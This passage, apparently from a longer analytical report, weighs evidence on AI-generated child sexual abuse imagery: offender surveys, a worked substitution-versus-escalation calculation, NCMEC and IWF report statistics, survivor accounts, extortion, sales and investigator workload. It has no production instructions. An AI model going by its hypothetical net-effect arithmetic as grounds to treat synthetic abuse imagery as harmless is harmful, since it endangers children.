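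These alarming numbers come from a small fraction of the people who saw the survey. More than 108,000 people opened it, and about 9,300 began answering. The survey was titled "Help us to help you", so those who finished it may have been unusually worried about themselves. Some respondents may also have hidden what they had done, or invented it. Insoll and colleagues suspect that the 42% is too low because respondents feared discovery, though they acknowledge that some confessions in such research may be false.

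A 2011 analysis by Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin combined earlier studies of CSAM offenders and found that the measured rate of contact offending depended heavily on the method. About 12% of offenders had an official record of a contact offence against a child, but 55% admitted one in studies that relied on their own accounts. Official records miss abuse that never reached the police, which is a reason for caution about studies that use convictions to show that viewers are harmless, and about comparing rates from the two kinds of study.

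Even an honest answer about contact "after viewing" does not show that viewing caused it. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who did not view CSAM, and a person who already wants contact with children may look at CSAM for that reason. Insoll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people began using CSAM only after they had abused a child, so viewing cannot explain their first offence. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, nevertheless use the 42% figure to support the claim that easy access to CSAM makes further abuse more likely. They also infer, more cautiously, that people who offend only online and people who offend in person may be partly separate populations.

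The judges in *Anderegg* met the same difficulty, and called the research results inconclusive in a footnote. The footnote cites a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which sets federal sentencing guidelines. The report found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during their offence. The judges did not define that phrase, so the figure should not be taken as a rate of contact offending. It describes people the authorities had caught, who may differ from those not caught. It also includes conduct before the possession offence, some of which may have come before the person ever viewed CSAM.

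The footnote contrasts that figure with the Commission's 2012 report, which concluded that most current research suggested that viewing CSAM does not "cause" people to commit sex offences "in the absence of other risk factors". That qualification matters because legislators worry most about people who do have other risk factors. The judges also quoted a 2009 paper by Kevin Williams and colleagues on why sexual fantasies and behaviour go together. Fantasies may encourage people to act, people may use fantasies to relive what they have already done, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may produce both. Researchers who survey people only once cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

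All of this evidence concerns CSAM of real children. It applies to photorealistic synthetic imagery to the extent that viewers respond to what a picture shows, regardless of how it was made. It is much less informative about people who use only synthetic imagery, because samples of CSAM offenders leave them out.

### Viewers of AI-generated imagery

The largest survey with questions about AI imagery recruited people in much the same way as Insoll and colleagues did. In its *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026), the Finnish child-rights organisation Protect Children presents answers it collected for Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, from adults searching for CSAM on the dark web. According to Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026), 29% of the 20,592 respondents had viewed AI-generated CSAM and 10% had created it. The 29% figure is uncertain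 because about 60% of respondents were not sure they could tell AI imagery from recorded abuse.

Slides by Soloveva, also titled *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, show that among viewers of AI-generated CSAM, some 77% viewed wholly generated imagery, 64% viewed altered images of real children, and 64% viewed modified versions of existing CSAM. Since the first two figures add up to 141%, at least 41% viewed both wholly generated and altered imagery. "Wholly generated" may also include generated likenesses of real children. The survey's totals therefore cannot be read as findings about people who view only purely synthetic imagery.

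The survey's recruitment method also makes successful substitution almost impossible to detect. People who had turned to synthetic imagery and stopped searching for CSAM would probably never have come across the survey, while those who had moved from synthetic imagery to CSAM of real children might well have. The survey can show that many people who search for CSAM also view AI imagery, but not how many others stopped searching because of it.

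In *Where's the harm?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Soloveva said that AI-generated CSAM always harms children and has a very high potential for escalation. She based this warning partly on Protect Children's earlier finding of a strong correlation between viewing CSAM and contacting children. But that correlation does not establish that viewing causes contact, even for CSAM of real children, and applying it to purely synthetic imagery requires the further assumption that the same correlation holds there.

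She also reported that some respondents called AI imagery a gateway, saying that its novelty wears off and leaves people wanting real material. Hotlines have recorded similar accounts. These accounts are better evidence of escalation than the correlation, because they describe how one kind of use leads to another. Escalation therefore likely happens to some people. To learn how common it is, researchers would also have to hear from people who used AI imagery and never moved on to real material.

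### How the net effect could go either way

An invented example shows why it matters both how often the imagery prevents abuse and how often it leads to it. Suppose that 10,000 people with a sexual interest in children gain access to purely synthetic imagery. Without it, 500 would abuse a child within ten years and 9,500 would not. If the imagery stops one in five of the 500, there are 100 fewer offenders. If it also leads 1% of the 9,500 to abuse a child, there are 95 more, and the total falls by five. If it leads 2% to do so, there are 190 more, and the total rises by 90.

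A small rate of escalation can cancel out a large rate of substitution because, in this example, people who would not otherwise offend outnumber those who would by nineteen to one. Let *p* be the share of people who would offend without the imagery, *s* the share of them it stops, and *e* the share of everyone else it leads to offend. The number of offenders rises if *e* exceeds *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*). With the invented numbers, it rises if *e* exceeds about 1.05%.

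Researchers would have to measure *s* and *e*, which is hard because both depend on what people would have done without the imagery, and those people may not know themselves. The Carleton, Lievesley and Harper, and Protect Children surveys give neither rate. A study that followed people for years, with a credible comparison group, might at least estimate the net effect, but it would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 500 offenders to 590. A study of that size would almost certainly miss a fall of five, even though the imagery would have changed what 195 people did.

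## Records from hotlines, police and prosecutions

Records from hotlines, police and courts cover events that somebody found, reported or prosecuted, so they do not depend on what viewers say about themselves. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm happens. The number of cases is a much weaker guide to how often it happens, because a case is found only if an analyst looks in the right place, a company runs the right scan or a police force decides to investigate. A case file cannot show what the offender would have done without the imagery. People who used it and harmed nobody, or who used it instead of abusing a child, rarely appear in these records.

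A new reporting rule can change the figures more than a change in crime does. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. Its count of AI-related reports, which began only in 2023, needs similar caution.

### What the totals count

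In 2025 IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, an increase of more than 26,000%. The total rose by only about a seventh, because the number of still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. IWF's analysts think people who make the material may have moved from stills to video as the technology became easier to get. IWF cautions that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24.com article, reports 6,310 for those six months.

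AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF acted on in 2025. The true share may be higher, because analysts log an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. IWF breaks its figures down by severity and by the apparent sex and age of the child, but not by whether the child is real. The 8,029 items logged as AI-generated therefore include an unknown number that are purely synthetic.

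That number may be especially prone to undercounting. The IWF says its analysts can often recognise some pictures as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never took place. They have no such clue when a convincing picture shows a child who does not exist, so they are more likely to record it as a photograph.

The American figures are much larger and easier to misread. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was scanning pictures and videos from the public web before training its models on them. Such a scan looks for CSAM already in circulation, not newly generated images. After human review, Amazon confirmed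 4,376 items as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.6%, as false positives.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides most of the remaining 400,000 or so into categories.

| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports | Could it involve purely synthetic imagery? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | Not as newly generated output; nearly all were false positives |
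| CSAM that companies found in other training data | 12,000+ | Not as newly generated output |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | Yes, but mixed with altered imagery and generated likenesses |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text | 30,000+ | Only if the uploaded file showed no real child |
| Use of AI on a CSAM file, without text | 145,000+ | Only if the original file showed no real child |
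| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | Mostly not about imagery |
| AI involved in some unclear way | 133,000+ | Unknown |

NCMEC also counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This total appears to combine the third, fourth and fifth rows. If so, about four-fifths of the reports concern the use of AI on existing CSAM files. No row separates out imagery of children who do not exist.

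Much of the public confusion came from one checkbox on the reporting form. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that companies tick "Generative AI" for many reasons, including finding old CSAM in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the Internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and none concerned generated material. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026, and by then it had appeared in the press release for a Senate bill. It also appears in research. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the same six months.

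### Survivors and the reuse of their images

The evidence that offenders generate new pictures of known victims is strong, because hotline analysts have seen the original material and can compare it with the new pictures. IWF describes a survivor it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on the old pictures and distributed the models for free. In December 2025, analysts counted 202 customised models on one forum, including some that reproduce the likenesses of identified victims.

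A survivor whom the Guardian called Megan said in 2024 that AI had made abuse from more than a decade earlier feel ongoing. She feared that altered pictures could make it look as though she had not been harmed. The former child actor Mara Wilson has written of "losing control of one's own narrative" after finding that people had used her picture in abuse imagery. These accounts establish that real people suffer, but a few public testimonies cannot show how common or severe the distress is. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that the known effects of circulating CSAM, such as shame and post-traumatic stress, will almost certainly persist when offenders alter it with AI, but say it is "not yet clear" whether AI-generated material causes a distinct pattern of trauma.

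Children who have never been abused also report fabricated pictures of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives figures from a British service that helps children get such pictures taken down. The service counted 397 reports in 2025 that included imagery the child believed was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. These counts rely on the child's judgement, and the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, but the reports come from identifiable children about pictures of themselves.

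All of this concerns altered imagery and generated likenesses. Some survivors object to all AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's policy statement on the subject, *Briefly*, reports their view that legal arguments separating "real" from "fake" material are fundamentally flawed. One survivor says that the existence of AI-generated CSAM "exploits real human victims". But neither NCMEC nor IWF cites a survey that asked survivors how they are affected by pictures that do not show them.

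Training data links purely synthetic imagery to survivors. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that a public dataset of about five billion captioned images contained links to CSAM. Investigators confirmed about 1,000 of the images as CSAM. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that developers trained early versions of a widely used image model on data that included at least some illegal material. The dataset's publisher later released a cleaned version, but people can still use models trained before then.

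This finding proves that pictures of real abuse were used to train a general-purpose model. It does not show how much they contributed to the model's capabilities, and a model can generate abuse imagery without being trained on any CSAM. The connection to real abuse is much closer when an offender deliberately trains a model on CSAM, because the output then clearly draws on those pictures even if it depicts no real child. The IWF says offenders routinely do this, but gives no estimate of how much purely synthetic imagery comes from such models.

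Amazon's confirmed finds show that web data still contained CSAM in 2025, two years after the Stanford report, and that a developer can remove at least some of it before training. A survivor's complaint about training data is therefore stronger against some models than others, but a finished picture seldom carries reliable evidence of which model produced it. The finds don't measure how much imagery people generate.

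### Grooming and extortion

In *Anderegg*, prosecutors concede that the images in the charges show no real child, but allege that the defendant sent some to a minor. According to the court's opinion on LAW.co, Meta told the CyberTipline in October 2023 that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. The user also explained in the messages how he had made it. Police traced the sender's account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices.

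If prosecutors prove the allegation, they will have shown that someone has used such imagery in this way, but not that it wore down the child's resistance or that he could not have sent adult pornography or a cartoon instead. They need not prove either point, because transferring obscene material to a minor is an offence whatever its effect.

There is little evidence on grooming beyond single cases. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite child-protection groups that describe offenders using "manipulated or fully synthetic" images to desensitise children. That phrase covers both images of the targeted child and images of no real person, and they give no count of either. NCMEC also warns of this use but does not say how often it occurs.

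The figures on extortion are better, but they concern imagery of the victim. In a 2024 analysis by Thorn and NCMEC, cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, 11% of the financial extortion reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual imagery of the child. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI to make the blackmail material. They also cite an Australian survey in which 41% of young victims said the material had been digitally manipulated. The two survey figures are not comparable, because digital manipulation need not involve AI.

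NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender then fabricated one and threatened the child with it. Purely synthetic imagery could not be used for such a threat, but an offender might use it earlier, while pretending to be another teenager. NCMEC mentions that offenders can use AI to create fake accounts, but it does not count how many extortion cases began with a sexual picture of an invented child.

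The total number of extortion cases doesn't measure AI's role either. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sexual extortion a day in 2025, and knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after becoming victims. In many of these cases, the offender tricked the child into sending a real picture.

### Sales and the production of real material

People sell AI-generated CSAM. IWF has found subscription sites that let customers generate sexual imagery of children, some of it clearly modelled on known victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe sales of both ready-made pictures and custom orders. In the best-known British prosecution, a court in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years in 2024 after he sold images made from photographs of real children, often to customers who knew the child. The case involved altered rather than purely synthetic imagery, and it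 shows that some buyers pay because the child is real.

A European police operation is more relevant to purely synthetic imagery. In February 2025 Europol announced that authorities from 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an investigation of a group that distributed wholly AI-generated CSAM. Europol said users made a "symbolic" payment to access the main suspect's platform. So there is some market for wholly generated imagery, although the token price suggests that the payment served partly to control who got in. The arrests do not show whether these customers spent less on CSAM of real children or went on to buy more of it.

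None of these records shows that synthetic imagery increases or reduces the production of real material. IWF's confirmed reports of all abuse imagery rose from 291,730 in 2024 to 312,030 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). By IWF's own count, reports containing realistic AI-generated imagery rose from 193 to 491, which accounts for about 300 of the 20,300 additional reports. These figures give little support to IWF's claim in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) that AI videos "fuel record levels" of such material.

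Hotlines mostly count circulation, so the remaining increase does not measure new abuse. NCMEC says that pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it has received over 20 years. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent it in 2025 were unique, and a unique image may still be decades old. Researchers cannot detect an effect on production from totals of reports and files. They would need to know how many children offenders newly abused each year to make material, and how that number differed where synthetic imagery was easier to get.

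### How a report reaches an investigator

Most reports come from companies, which find suspected CSAM by comparing uploaded files with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known CSAM, by using software that recognises likely abuse, or through users' complaints. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) points out in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) that hash-matching is designed to find copies and slight variations, so it can miss a newly generated picture.

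NCMEC then sorts the files. Its systems recognise those that staff have already labelled, so analysts can concentrate on newer imagery. The analysts record what a file shows and the child's estimated age, and look for signs that a child is in immediate danger. In 2025 they labelled 14.6 million files and escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent. NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence took place so it can refer the report to the right police force. About 77% of reports go abroad.

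An investigator who receives the report may seek account records from the company, search a suspect's home and examine the devices found there. If the child is unknown, specialists look in the picture for clues to the child's identity and location. If the picture is synthetic, they may spend a good deal of effort searching for a child who does not exist.

Realistic synthetic imagery causes trouble out of proportion to its volume because analysts give priority to files they have not seen before, which may show abuse that is still going on. A newly generated picture of an unknown child looks just like such a file, so analysts have to deal with it alongside the most urgent cases. Once an analyst has labelled an image, later copies take little work, but anyone with a model can keep producing new images.

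Analysts have extra work because companies leave most synthetic files unlabelled, so analysts must identify them themselves. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Mistaking a real picture for a synthetic one leaves a real child without help, which is a more serious error than sending police to look for a fictional child. Investigators therefore have good reason to treat doubtful pictures as real. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that offenders can use AI to remove details from a photograph that would have helped to locate the child. Such a photograph is altered rather than purely synthetic, but it is easier to mistake for fiction because convincing synthetic pictures exist.

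The time this takes is unknown. IWF calls it "significant", but neither IWF nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues give a measurement. NCMEC's 158,000 files amount to about 53,000 a year. To use two hypothetical times, resolving them would require five full-time staff at ten minutes per file, or about 250 at a working day per file. The files include likenesses and altered imagery as well as images of no real person.

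Uninformative reports are also a burden, and their number, at least, is known. Amazon filed 1.1 million reports that NCMEC could not act on. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that they contained "very little to almost no information". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not even include the files in question. The problem came from how Amazon screened its training data, and a ban on synthetic imagery would not have prevented it. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

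Missed victims are even harder to count, because an unidentified child does not appear in the records as a victim. NCMEC, the IWF, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not document any case in which police set a picture aside as synthetic and later found that the child was real. Police could look for such cases by comparing files they had dismissed as AI-generated with children identified since. That would give a minimum number, because it would leave out children who are still unidentified.
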